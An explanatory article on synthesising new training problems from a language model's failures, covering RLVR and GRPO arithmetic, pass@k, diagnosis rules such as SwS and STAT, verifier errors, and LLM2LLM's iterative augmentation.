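# Synthesizing new training problems from a language model's failures

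## What targeted problem synthesis is and the training it feeds

Targeted problem synthesis makes training data for a language model from that model's own mistakes. Researchers run the model on a set of problems and find the ones it keeps getting wrong. A second model, or sometimes the same one, then writes new problems that require the missing skill, and the first model trains on them. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a program can check a final answer with little computation. Code is the next most natural setting, because a program can check solutions by running tests.

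The student is the model being trained. A teacher is any model that diagnoses the student's failures, writes problems for it or supplies answers. The teacher is often stronger than the student, but it need not be.

### One failed problem and its variants

Suppose a student model is asked what a £50 coat costs after a shop raises its price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The answer is £48, because the cut applies to £60 and takes off £12. The student answers £50 on every attempt. It seems to treat a rise and a fall of the same percentage as cancelling out.

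The coat problem can now serve as a seed, an existing problem from which a teacher makes new ones, called variants. Here are five.

| Kind of variant | New problem | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded | A coat sells for £50. The price goes up 20%, and the next week the shop takes 20% off the new price. What does a buyer pay? | £48 |
| Related | A town of 2,000 people grows by 10% one year and shrinks by 10% the next. How many people live there now? | 1,980 |
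| Easier | A coat costs £60 and the shop cuts the price by 20%. What does it cost now? | £48 |
| Harder | After a 20% rise and then a 20% cut, a coat costs £72. What did it cost at first? | £75 |
| One condition changed | A shop raises the price of a £50 coat by 20%, then takes off 20% of the original price. What does it cost now? | £50 |

Researchers ask teachers for all of these. *RESCUE* (2026), a paper on repairing model errors, uses separate prompts for rewording a problem and for writing related ones. The first preserves every name, number and answer, and the second asks for 100 similar problems with new names and numbers but the same solution procedure. The untargeted baseline in *Socratic-Zero* (2025) includes prompts for making a problem harder or easier by altering at least three of its components. In the targeted version, the teacher also receives an analysis of the student's error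 and must write a problem aimed at that error.

The last row of the table follows a suggestion in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), whose instructions are to write examples where changing one key condition changes the correct behaviour, and to avoid mere paraphrase. A student that trains only on rewordings of the coat problem and related problems could learn the rule "answer slightly less than the starting figure", which works on those problems but fails when the second percentage is taken from the original price.

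### Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR

New problems feed two kinds of training, and the two need different things from a problem.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce solutions it is given. For the town problem, the training example would be the question followed by a worked solution: 10% of 2,000 is 200, which gives 2,200; 10% of 2,200 is 220, which leaves 1,980. Each training step makes the student slightly more likely to write that solution, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Nothing checks the student's work during the update, but a verifier, which is whatever marks an attempt right or wrong, can filter the solutions before training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a common method called rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes several solutions to each question, those with wrong answers are removed, and the model trains on the rest.

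In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student writes its own attempts, called rollouts, without being given a solution. The verifier marks each attempt, and the mark is the reward. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on text.

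*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they do with a response. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a stored reference answer. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by running a program on a test suite or a formal proof through the proof checker Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response against a reference. The town problem needs only an answer checker, with 1,980 as the reference answer.

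Supervised fine-tuning needs a solution good enough to copy. RLVR doesn't need a solution, but it does need a reference answer or tests. Because of how its updates are calculated, it also needs a student that sometimes succeeds.

### How GRPO turns marks into training

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from *DeepSeekMath*. The student makes a group of G rollouts on one problem. Rollout *i* earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the verifier marks it right and 0 if not, and its advantage is

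$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The advantage multiplies the update for every token in that rollout. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one, for a total of 1.5. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives $\sigma$ = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

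| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

With right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update from one problem equals σ times the contrast between its correct and wrong rollouts, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. So for a given contrast, an even split, which has the largest σ, produces the largest update. A single success still gets the largest individual weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that if the student reached that right answer by luck, GRPO reinforces the lucky reasoning at +2.65.

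Implementations vary slightly in how they compute the advantage. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, which changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54. Some variants don't divide by σ and get +0.75 and −0.25. The top and bottom rows of the table are the same in every variant. When every rollout fails, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the advantage are both zero, and the eight attempts, in Koyluoglu's words, "change no parameter". The same happens when all eight succeed.

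How often this happens depends on the student's chance *p* of solving the problem in one attempt. All eight marks agree with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% at *p* = 0.5, about 66% at 0.05, and about 92% at 0.01. More rollouts help when a problem is hard but possible, though no number is enough at *p* = 0. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 5% chance of success needs 69 rollouts to produce 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, while one with a 50% chance needs 11.

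### Why the failed problem itself is not enough

The coat problem is the best evidence of what this student cannot do, but training on it with RLVR does nothing. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, start from the observation that problems the student always fails are as useless for the update as problems it always solves, though the failures show where it needs to improve. Many training pipelines filter out both kinds. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, object that filtering can only select from what a corpus already holds, so it discards the hard problems along with the information in them. They propose using a hard problem as a specification for writing new ones. The student cannot learn from the coat problem, but it may solve the town problem three times in eight, which would give GRPO a usable training signal. The hope is that skill gained on the town problem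 carries over to the coat problem.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because the student can learn from it without first succeeding at the task. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used both methods on the same set of tasks to train a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in the training of other models. The grader scored answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit. On the harder test tasks, the student averaged 0.309 before training. Sixty steps of GRPO raised the average to 0.325, while fine-tuning on 1,200 worked examples raised it to 0.828. Adding GRPO after fine-tuning, which is the standard order, gave 0.830, and the main statistical test detected no gain over fine-tuning alone.

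Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that the remaining errors were mostly systematic. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks that the fine-tuned student had not mastered, its three test attempts all earned the same score, so GRPO would have had few score differences to learn from. The setting also favoured fine-tuning because the program that generated the tasks also generated the answers, so the examples were perfect. Few real projects have such examples. When the student fails a problem that the teacher also finds hard, a solution worth copying may not exist, and even a good solution to one coat problem may teach the student little about other kinds of problems.

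### Pass@k

A student that fails a problem eight times in a row might still solve it with more attempts, so researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts solves a problem, usually averaged over a test set. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate it. Sample *n* rollouts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of *k* from the *n* would include a correct one:

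$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct rollouts out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25. There are 70 ways to pick four rollouts from the eight, and 15 of them contain no correct rollout, so the pass@4 estimate is 55/70, or 0.79. The gap between accuracy and pass@k can also be wide on real tasks. Codex, the early code-writing model in Chen and colleagues' paper, solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

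Large values of k pick up solutions that a handful of rollouts would almost certainly miss. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) gives the example of a student with a 1% chance of success per attempt, who has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, while a student with a 0.01% chance per attempt has only a 2.5% chance. With eight rollouts, the two would usually look identical.

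### From augmenting everything to augmenting failures

Targeted problem synthesis grew out of data augmentation, which enlarges a small training set with altered copies of its examples. In image recognition, this meant rotating, cropping or recolouring every picture and keeping its label. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) objected that such schemes ignore what the model has already learned. Their alternative, developed for car detection in autonomous driving, already contained most of the later method. They built a generator that placed cars on road scenes, ran the detector on the resulting images, and added only the ones it got wrong to the training set. The correct labels were available automatically because the generator had set each car's position. They also tabulated the features of the failed images to find patterns, such as white cars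 driving away on forest roads, and steered the generator towards them.

Work on language models went through the same two stages. *MetaMath* (2023) expanded a whole set of mathematics questions by rewording them and by writing versions that require backward reasoning (like the £72 coat question in the table above). *LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) had a teacher model write new examples only from those the student model got wrong. Both used supervised fine-tuning. Correct answers and suitable difficulty became far more important with the move to RLVR, because a wrong reference answer rewards the wrong rollouts and a problem that is too easy or too hard yields no update.

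### The steps and the two main risks

Published methods vary a good deal, but a full pipeline for RLVR runs roughly as follows.

1. Find the weaknesses. Run the student several times on existing problems, collect those it keeps failing, and work out what skill the failures share.
2. Write new problems that exercise that skill.
3. Secure a correct reference answer or adequate tests for each new problem, and throw out any that make no sense.
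4. Set the difficulty. Run the student on the new problems and keep those it solves some of the time. If the £72 coat comes back with no successes in eight, it goes, or it becomes a seed in its turn.
5. Train the student, usually on old and new problems together, and test it on problems it has not seen.

Liang and colleagues carry out this whole sequence. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) covers part of it. It keeps problems that a model fails in all five attempts, has another model hypothesise which concepts and skills the first model lacks, and writes harder problems from the hypotheses.

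One risk to weigh against any gain in accuracy is narrowing, a loss of range either in the tasks the student trains on or in what it can do afterwards. If a pipeline keeps generating percentage problems, the student has less training time for everything else. The student may also settle on one solution method and lose others, so that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls below its level before training. Researchers have often reported this second pattern after RLVR, perhaps too readily. Yang re-examined nine public models at the usual limits on response length and found that only one met a strict statistical standard for the pattern, and only barely. With longer responses and fresh problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed the pattern and two with 7 billion did not.

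The other risk is verifier coverage, the range of tasks and attempts that a verifier can mark correctly. Problems outside that range tend to be dropped before training starts. Liang and colleagues told their problem-writing model to avoid proofs, multi-part questions and multiple choice, so training did not address any weaknesses the student had in writing proofs. Marking errors on the remaining problems affect both problem writing and training. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, format or notation. A pipeline that treats such rejections as real failures will write problems for a weakness the student does not have. Wrong answers marked as correct are worse once training begins, because GRPO reinforces them and the student produces more of them.

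## Deciding which failures show a weakness

Eight failures in a row on the coat problem may mean that the student is weak at percentages. They may also mean that the stored answer is wrong, that the checker accepts "48" but not "£48.00", or that the student ran out of tokens. All of these produce the same marks, so a pipeline needs a way to tell real weaknesses from these other causes.

### Watching solve rates during training

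Liang and colleagues look for weaknesses while the student trains. They put it through 200 steps of RLVR on an existing problem set, with eight rollouts per problem, and record its solve rate $a_t$ on each problem in each epoch (one pass through the set). Their SwS rule flags a problem as a weakness if two conditions hold over the $T$ epochs:

$$\max_t a_t < 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{slope}(a_1,\dots,a_T) < 0$$

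The rule flags a problem if the student gets fewer than half its rollouts right in every epoch and its solve rate trends downwards. For a student with 7 billion parameters, it flagged 915 problems in MATH-12k, a training set of competition problems. For a student with 32 billion parameters, it flagged 1,905 of 17,545 problems from a harder collection.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because a problem avoids the flag if the student reaches 50% in even one epoch. If the student's true solve rate on a problem stays at 30%, it will get at least four of eight rollouts right in about 19% of epochs, which gives it an 88% chance of reaching 50% at least once in ten epochs. If its true solve rate stays at 10%, it has a 95% chance of staying below 50% in all ten. So the first condition is reasonably good at picking out problems the student finds very hard.

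The second condition is harder to defend. The examples below apply the rule to five possible histories, assuming the slope comes from an ordinary straight-line fit.

| Correct rollouts out of 8, by epoch | Trend | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 | Falling | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Rising | No |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Falling | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Rising | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Flat | No |

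Leaving out the second history makes sense because ordinary training is already fixing that problem. But the third and fourth differ only in when one success happened, which could easily be luck. The rule also misses the last history. A problem at zero in every epoch has a slope of zero, so it fails the requirement for a negative slope. This contradicts the paper's description of the rule as capturing problems the student "consistently fails to solve". Liang and colleagues repeat the negative-slope requirement on their project page. Anyone reusing the method should check how the released code treats flat histories. Changing "less than zero" to "zero or less" would make the formula match the description.

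Taken literally, the rule finds problems on which the student got worse during training. Some of those declines may be side effects of training rather than weaknesses the student had at the start.

### Why the diagnosis comes after some training

Running the student once before any training and collecting the problems it fails would take less compute than a preliminary RLVR run. Liang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives by sampling eight responses to each MATH-12k problem from three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, the same model after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, and the model after the preliminary RLVR run. The RLVR version did best, followed by the base model and then the fine-tuned version.

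They argue against using the base model to find weaknesses because many of its failures have little to do with mathematics. A base model may work out the price of the coat but not put the answer in the place the checker reads. Its results also depend heavily on the prompt template. A short RLVR run fixes many of these failures, which shows that they were not serious weaknesses.

Fine-tuning the student on human-written solutions for too many epochs makes it memorise them, which hides its weaknesses, but after too few epochs it hasn't adapted to the task. The solutions may also be poor examples for it to learn from.

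The second stage of training continues from the model that the preliminary run produces, so the computation isn't wasted. However, the argument for this run applies mostly to base models. A student that has already been trained extensively to follow instructions and answer questions has fewer failures of this kind, and researchers can reasonably diagnose it without a preliminary run.

### Naming the missing skills

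*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) mostly starts from students of that kind. Its method, STAT, first finds difficult questions without using reference answers. It scores each step of the student's response with a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. STAT classifies a question as difficult if the final step's score or the average score across steps is 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less.

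He and colleagues checked this filter against the true answers for a student model with 1.5 billion parameters. It caught 92% of the wrong responses, and 70% of the responses it flagged were wrong. Out of every 100 responses, it flagged about 43 of the 47 wrong ones and 19 of the 53 right ones. Some of those 19 may deserve the flag, because a student can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

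The reward model may not be worth using. He and colleagues also tried sampling five responses to each question and calling the question difficult if no answer appeared twice. This method classified 79.8% of questions correctly, compared with 78.0% for the reward model.

In the second stage, a teacher (GPT-4o-mini) reads each difficult question along with the student's response and a list of skills for the question's branch of mathematics. The full list has 128 skills, about 18 for each of seven branches. The teacher judges whether the response is correct, explains any error, and names the skills the student needs to improve. STAT does this for 500 difficult questions and finds two or three missing skills for each. These skills make up the Missing-Skill-Profile. STAT uses the number of times a skill appears in the profile to decide how many training problems to select or write for it.

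The teacher's labels are only partly reliable. The teacher, GPT-4o-mini, isn't given a reference answer, and it gets only 69.1% on MATH, the benchmark these questions come from. When asked to check its own labels, it confirmed 70% of them, while a second teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with 43%. Picking two or three skills at random from the list of 18 would have matched about 14%, so the labels do carry information, but more than half of them depend on which teacher is used. Some of the disagreement probably comes from overlap in the list, which includes both "algebraic expression skills" and "algebraic manipulation skills". Random errors matter less once STAT combines the labels from 500 questions, but a teacher that habitually and wrongly picks the same skill would distort the whole profile.

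### Topic, concept, skill and failure mode

One of He and colleagues' examples shows how much depends on the type of label. The question describes the ellipse $kx^2 + y^2 = 1$ and a circle that passes through its two foci and touches it at two points on the x-axis, and asks for *k*. The student handles the geometry correctly and reaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{k-1}}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

which gives *k* = 2. It then "simplifies" this into an equation with identical sides and concludes that *k* could be anything.

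| Label | What it describes | For this failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | The branch of mathematics | Analytic geometry |
| Concept | The ideas in the question | Foci of an ellipse, tangent circles |
| Skill | An operation the student got wrong | Solving equations |
| Failure mode | The mistake itself | Turns a solvable equation into an identity and concludes that every value works |

Topic and concept labels depend only on the question, so they are easy to produce and fairly stable. Liang and colleagues group failed problems by topic, then have a model extract the concepts from each one to use in writing new problems. For the ellipse question, that would probably lead to more practice with ellipses, which this student doesn't need. He and colleagues saw the same problem when they searched for similar questions by comparing text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The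 search matched on ellipses and missed the trouble with equations.

Labeling a failure by skill or failure mode requires reading the student's attempt. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions of failure modes in a system built for an AI tutor in Vietnamese schools. After a task, a model writes down the error, its suspected cause and a way to correct it. Such a description is the most specific guide to what a new problem should exercise, but it's also the easiest to get wrong, and few failures will have exactly the same description.

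Whether new problems target topics or skills changes which problems get written. For the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, STAT's filter marked 75.9% of intermediate algebra questions and 70.1% of precalculus questions as difficult, but only 33.2% of prealgebra questions and 29.7% of algebra questions. Targeting by topic would therefore give elementary algebra the least attention. But solving equations and basic arithmetic are among the skills most often listed as missing in the model's profile, so the model seems to be making elementary mistakes in advanced problems.

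One objection is that almost every problem involves solving an equation, so that skill would top any count of failures. He and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that the skills most often missing are not the ones that appear most often in the MATH training set. A better test would be to divide the failures on each skill by the number of problems that need it, as Liang and colleagues do for topics.

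### Failures that show no weakness

A student can fail every rollout on a problem by chance. With a true solve rate of 10%, it will fail all 8 rollouts 43% of the time ($0.9^8 = 0.43$), all 16 rollouts 19% of the time, and all 32 rollouts 3% of the time. Even a student with a 31% solve rate has a 5% chance of failing all 8.

How many zeros come from luck depends on the mix of problems. If a set contains 1,000 problems that the student solves 10% of the time and 100 that it can never solve, about 530 will show no success in eight attempts, and 430 of those will be solvable. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems on which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had scored zero out of eight, and sampled the same model again without training it. It solved 9.5% of them at least once, and 1.7% of all the new attempts were correct. With a 10% solve rate on every problem, it would have solved 57%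 of them at least once, so most of the zeros in this collection reflected real difficulty.

A 10% solve rate is still poor, but GRPO could train on the problem directly with enough rollouts, so it is a mistake to treat it as untrainable and use it only as a seed. Sampling a second batch of eight takes little compute and is a way to check whether the model sometimes solves the problem.

**Wrong reference answers.** If the stored answer to the coat problem is £50, a student that correctly answers £48 every time will score zero. Wrong reference answers are therefore more common among apparent failures than among other problems, and we can estimate how much more common from an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They had a weaker model answer 500 test problems whose true answers were known, and kept the 444 on which more than half of its attempts agreed. About 25 of those answers were wrong.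 They then dropped 37 problems on which the student matched the weaker model's answer less than a quarter of the time, which left about 10 wrong answers among 407. So about 15 of the 37 dropped problems, or 40%, had wrong answers, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

Human-checked problem sets have fewer errors than that, but the risk returns when synthetic problems are used as seeds for more problems. Lu and colleagues had three models check 150 of their finished synthetic mathematics problems, and all three rejected 8% of the answers.

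One safeguard is to require that some other model can reach the stored answer. Lu and colleagues try a pool of five strong teachers and discard a problem if none of them reaches that answer. This also discards some sound problems that are too hard for every teacher. Using several teachers limits the loss, since the best single teacher solved only 59 of 98 hard problems with one attempt at each.

**Verifier errors.** Checkers can reject correct answers because of their format. Extra rollouts won't reveal this, because a student model that writes "forty-eight pounds" once will probably write it every time. Running a second checker helps. For their evaluations, Liang and colleagues combine two rule-based checkers because each accepts correct answers that the other misses. Reading a sample of the rejected responses before writing new problems also helps. Agents that use tools can fail for other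 reasons, such as a server that doesn't respond. Nguyen and colleagues keep infrastructure faults and ambiguous inputs out of their system's record of failures.

**Truncated answers.** Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and training runs cap the length to save computation. An attempt that hits the cap usually has no final answer and gets a zero. Lu and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the cap for gpt-oss-120b. The model failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of problems with a 16,000-token cap, but on only 10.6% with a 64,000-token cap. The model could therefore solve about two thirds of the apparently hard problems at least once when it had room to finish.

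Those percentages are for 15,470 problems that a different model, GPT-5-nano, does not solve every time, so most of the easy problems had already been removed. In the full collection of about 78,000 problems, gpt-oss-120b failed every attempt on 6.3% with a cap of 32,000 tokens. The cap would have a smaller effect, in percentage points, on the full collection.

Lu and colleagues call a problem "verified hard" only if it has a verified solution, the student fails every attempt, and every attempt ends before the length cap. The SwS rule has no length condition, although Liang and colleagues cap responses at 8,192 tokens.

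A truncated attempt can still show a weakness, since the student may have been repeating the same steps without progress until it hit the token cap. Running the problem again with a larger cap helps separate these attempts from ones that only needed more tokens. If the student then succeeds, it has the necessary skill but uses too many tokens, and practice in writing shorter solutions would help it more than new problems on the same topic.

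Lists of failures also don't transfer well between models. Lu and colleagues found that switching from GPT-5-nano to gpt-oss-120b, with the same problems and the same cap, moved 32.3% of the problems between "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved".

### Whether failures cluster

Targeted synthesis assumes that failures share causes. If every failure were unrelated to the rest, training on new problems written from one would not help the model with the others.

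Nguyen and colleagues measured how often failures recur. Their agent attempted 500 tasks on Formula, a financial reasoning benchmark, and failed 142, judged against the true answers. For each failure, they embedded the written description of the error and its cause, then counted later failures whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that one (1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction). Of the 142 failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 resembled at least five, and 17 resembled at least twenty.

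This result is suggestive but lacks a baseline. One model wrote the descriptions, and they cover one narrow kind of task, so many might score above 0.8 whatever the errors were. Comparing descriptions of failures that people had judged unrelated would show how much of the 81% to discount. The agent also learned by editing the notes in its prompt while its weights stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show that the same errors would persist after training.

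The skill profiles in STAT also suggest that failures are not isolated accidents. The skills that models most often lacked were mostly the same across model sizes and developers, although some of this overlap could come from using the same teacher to label all the failures. A stronger test is whether practice on one failure improves performance on others in the same group.

### Dividing the budget between topics

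Once the failures have labels, a pipeline has to decide how many new problems each group gets. Liang and colleagues divide a total budget *N* in proportion to failure rates:

$$N_D = N \cdot \frac{F_D}{\sum_j F_j}$$

where $F_D$ is the share of problems in topic *D* that the SwS rule flagged. Suppose the failure rates are 30% in geometry, 15% in algebra and 5% in number theory. They add up to 50%, so geometry gets 30/50 of the budget, algebra 15/50 and number theory 5/50. With a budget of one million candidate problems, the figure Liang and colleagues use, that makes 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000. They apply the same weights again after filtering. If enough candidates survive, a final set of 40,000 would have 24,000, 12,000 and 4,000.

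The formula uses rates rather than counts, which favours small topics. If the original set has 1,000 geometry problems, 4,000 in algebra and 10,000 in number theory, the flagged problems number 300, 600 and 500. Geometry gets 2,000 candidates for every flagged problem, while number theory gets 200. That may be right if geometry is neglected, but 300 seeds then have to supply the variety for 600,000 candidates.

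The formula also doesn't distinguish a weak topic from one with faulty problems. If two thirds of the geometry failures come from diagrams missing from the questions or from wrong stored answers, geometry's true failure rate is 10%, and the correct split is about 333,000 for geometry, 500,000 for algebra and 167,000 for number theory. The faulty problems have nearly doubled geometry's share, with the extra taken mostly from algebra, where the student needs the most help. Checking a few dozen flagged problems in each topic before dividing the budget would catch an error this large.

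If the code follows the printed formula, the flat-trend gap does even more damage at this stage. If the student scored zero on every problem in a topic in every epoch, none of those problems would be flagged, so the topic's failure rate would be zero and it would get no budget.

A topic's failure rate, even if accurate, may be high because the topic is far beyond the student, and most of the new problems would then be too hard to train on. Failure rates by topic also don't show a weakness that is spread over every topic, such as errors in solving equations.

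### Keeping test questions out of the diagnosis

If researchers diagnose the student on the same questions they later use to measure its progress, the score will overstate that progress for two reasons. First, if the coat problem is in the test and the student trains on a reworded version with the same answer, its success is little evidence that it understands percentages. Second, problems chosen because the student failed them include some that it failed by bad luck, and it will do better on those next time even without training. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model solved 9.5% of its former failures on the second try, so it would have seemed to improve.

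Liang and colleagues diagnose on training problems and test on separate benchmarks, so the two don't overlap. STAT, by He and colleagues, needed another source of diagnostic questions because its students had already trained on the MATH training set. It splits the 5,000 questions in the MATH test set at random, using 1,000 to find missing skills and the other 4,000 to measure accuracy. To generate new problems, STAT gives the teacher three examples from the training set that need the missing skill, so the diagnostic questions don't serve as seeds either.

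A random split separates the 4,000 test questions from the 1,000 diagnostic ones, but both sets come from the same competitions. A gain on the test questions therefore shows that the profile applies to similar questions, and testing whether it applies more widely requires other benchmarks. Choosing training settings can also leak information from the test set. He and colleagues choose the learning rate for each training method by its accuracy on MATH. If they measured that accuracy on the 4,000 test questions, the reported scores are slightly too high for every method, and it would have been safer to use the 1,000 diagnostic questions.

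## Having a stronger model write related problems

After a pipeline collects the student's failures, a teacher model uses them to write new practice problems. Four published methods differ mainly in what they include in the teacher's prompt. LLM2LLM (Lee and colleagues) includes the failed problem and its worked answer. SwS (Liang and colleagues) includes a list of concepts drawn from failed problems. STAT-Syn, the version of STAT in which He and colleagues generate new problems, includes the name of a skill and three existing problems that need it. *Logics-STEM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a document on a similar subject. None of the four includes the student's wrong attempt in the prompt for writing problems.

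The table gives invented examples of what each method might produce from the coat problem.

| Method | What the teacher reads | A problem it might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM2LLM | The coat problem and its worked answer | The price of an £80 lamp rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. What does it cost now? (£75) |
| SwS | Concepts such as "percentages" and "systems of equations" | Two numbers add up to 90, and one is 20% smaller than the other. What is the smaller number? (40) |
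| STAT-Syn | The skill "ratio and proportion" and three problems that need it | A recipe for six people uses 450 g of flour. How much do ten people need? (750 g) |
| Logics-STEM | A textbook page on investment returns | A fund loses 40% in a year. What gain would restore it? (66.7%) |

The student had trouble applying the second percentage to a new starting figure. The problems about the lamp and the fund both require this, but the ones about the two numbers and the recipe don't, even though they belong to the right area of mathematics. A better choice of concepts or skill would have helped.

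### LLM2LLM: one new example per failure

The oldest of the four methods dates from March 2024 and uses supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues start with a small set of seeds and repeat this loop ten times:

1. Fine-tune the student on the seeds and on every example written so far, starting again from the original pretrained model.
2. Test it on the seeds.
3. For each seed it gets wrong, show the teacher the question and the worked answer, and ask for one similar question with its own worked answer.
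4. Add the new examples to the training set.

The student trains on the seeds before step 2, so a failure here is a problem it still gets wrong after training on the solution. This is a stricter criterion than failing a problem it hasn't trained on.

In the main experiments, the student was Llama-2-7B and the teacher was GPT-3.5. The teacher's instructions for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, include replacing names and numbers so that the student can't rely on memory. The example in the prompt, however, keeps the same name and story. In the seed problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. In the variant, Betty wants a $150 wallet and has saved $30, her parents give her $20, and her grandparents give three times as much as her parents. The variant is slightly easier because the student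 no longer has to work out half the price.

A filter then removes new examples that overlap almost completely with earlier ones. Lee and colleagues deliberately made the filter lenient to keep the new data close to the task. The synthetic GSM8K examples had an average word overlap of 52% with the training problems, compared with 26% for the test problems.

Generating examples over ten rounds led to higher accuracy than generating them in one. With 100 GSM8K seeds, ten rounds produced 471 new examples and a test accuracy of 23.7%. In the one-round version, the teacher wrote five examples for each failure straight away, which produced 490 examples but an accuracy of only 16.3%. On CaseHOLD, where the student picks the correct statement of a court's ruling, accuracy was 64.5% with ten rounds and 59.9% with one.

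Much of the benefit of repeated rounds may come from repeated diagnosis. The one-round version produced 490 examples at five per failure, which means the student failed 98 of the 100 seeds. The student was so weak after its first training run that choosing only its failures hardly targeted anything. Over ten rounds, the teacher wrote for an average of 47 seeds per round, and seeds the student had mastered stopped using up the budget.

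GSM8K has no separate development set, so Lee and colleagues report the best test score from any round. This favours the ten-round version, which has more chances at a lucky result. With 1,319 test problems, sampling error at this accuracy is only about one percentage point, so such luck is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap, although differences between training runs could add further noise.

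Restarting from the pretrained model each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's student, GSM8K accuracy was 14.7% and the loop produced only 230 new examples, probably because the student had memorised more of the seeds and so left fewer failures to base new problems on.

### What goes wrong with variants of variants

The teacher in LLM2LLM writes new examples only from the original seeds. Lee and colleagues also tried letting it write from any training example the student got wrong, including those the teacher had written earlier. On GSM8K, this produced 4,302 new examples instead of 471, but accuracy fell from 23.75% to 18.3%. On CaseHOLD, it produced 351 instead of 198, and accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.75%.

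The extra volume comes from compounding. If the student fails a share *p* of the training set in every round, 100 seeds grow as follows over *j* rounds:

$$\text{seeds only: } 100\,(1 + jp) \qquad\qquad \text{variants of variants: } 100\,(1+p)^j$$

Growth to 4,402 examples in ten rounds corresponds to a failure share of about 46% per round. At that rate, the average synthetic example is about three rewrites away from a human-written problem, and a few are eight rewrites away.

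Each rewrite can introduce an error that later rewrites copy, so examples further from their seed are more likely to contain one. Lee and colleagues generated new examples only from the seeds because they had noticed logical errors in some of the teacher's early output. If 5% of rewrites introduce a lasting error, an example three rewrites from its seed has a 14% chance of containing one, and an example eight rewrites away has a 34% chance. Choosing examples by failure probably makes this worse, because a variant with a wrong answer is harder for the student to fit, so it is more likely to count as a failure and become the source of the next variant.

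Variants can also drift away from the original problems without containing errors. The teacher tends to use certain phrasings, number sizes and stories, and repeated rewriting moves the examples towards them. Lee and colleagues suggest that this kind of drift may explain the lower accuracy.

The experiment doesn't separate these causes from dilution of the 100 human-written seeds, which made up 18% of the smaller training set and 2% of the larger one. Training on the seeds plus a random 471 of the 4,302 examples would show whether the examples were worse. Until someone runs that test, writing from the original seeds is the safer choice, and it also costs less.

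### SwS: recombining the concepts behind failures

Liang and colleagues base new problems less directly on the failed ones. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists the concepts that each failed problem involves. The pipeline then assembles new sets of concepts within one topic, such as geometry, and the same model writes a problem for each set.

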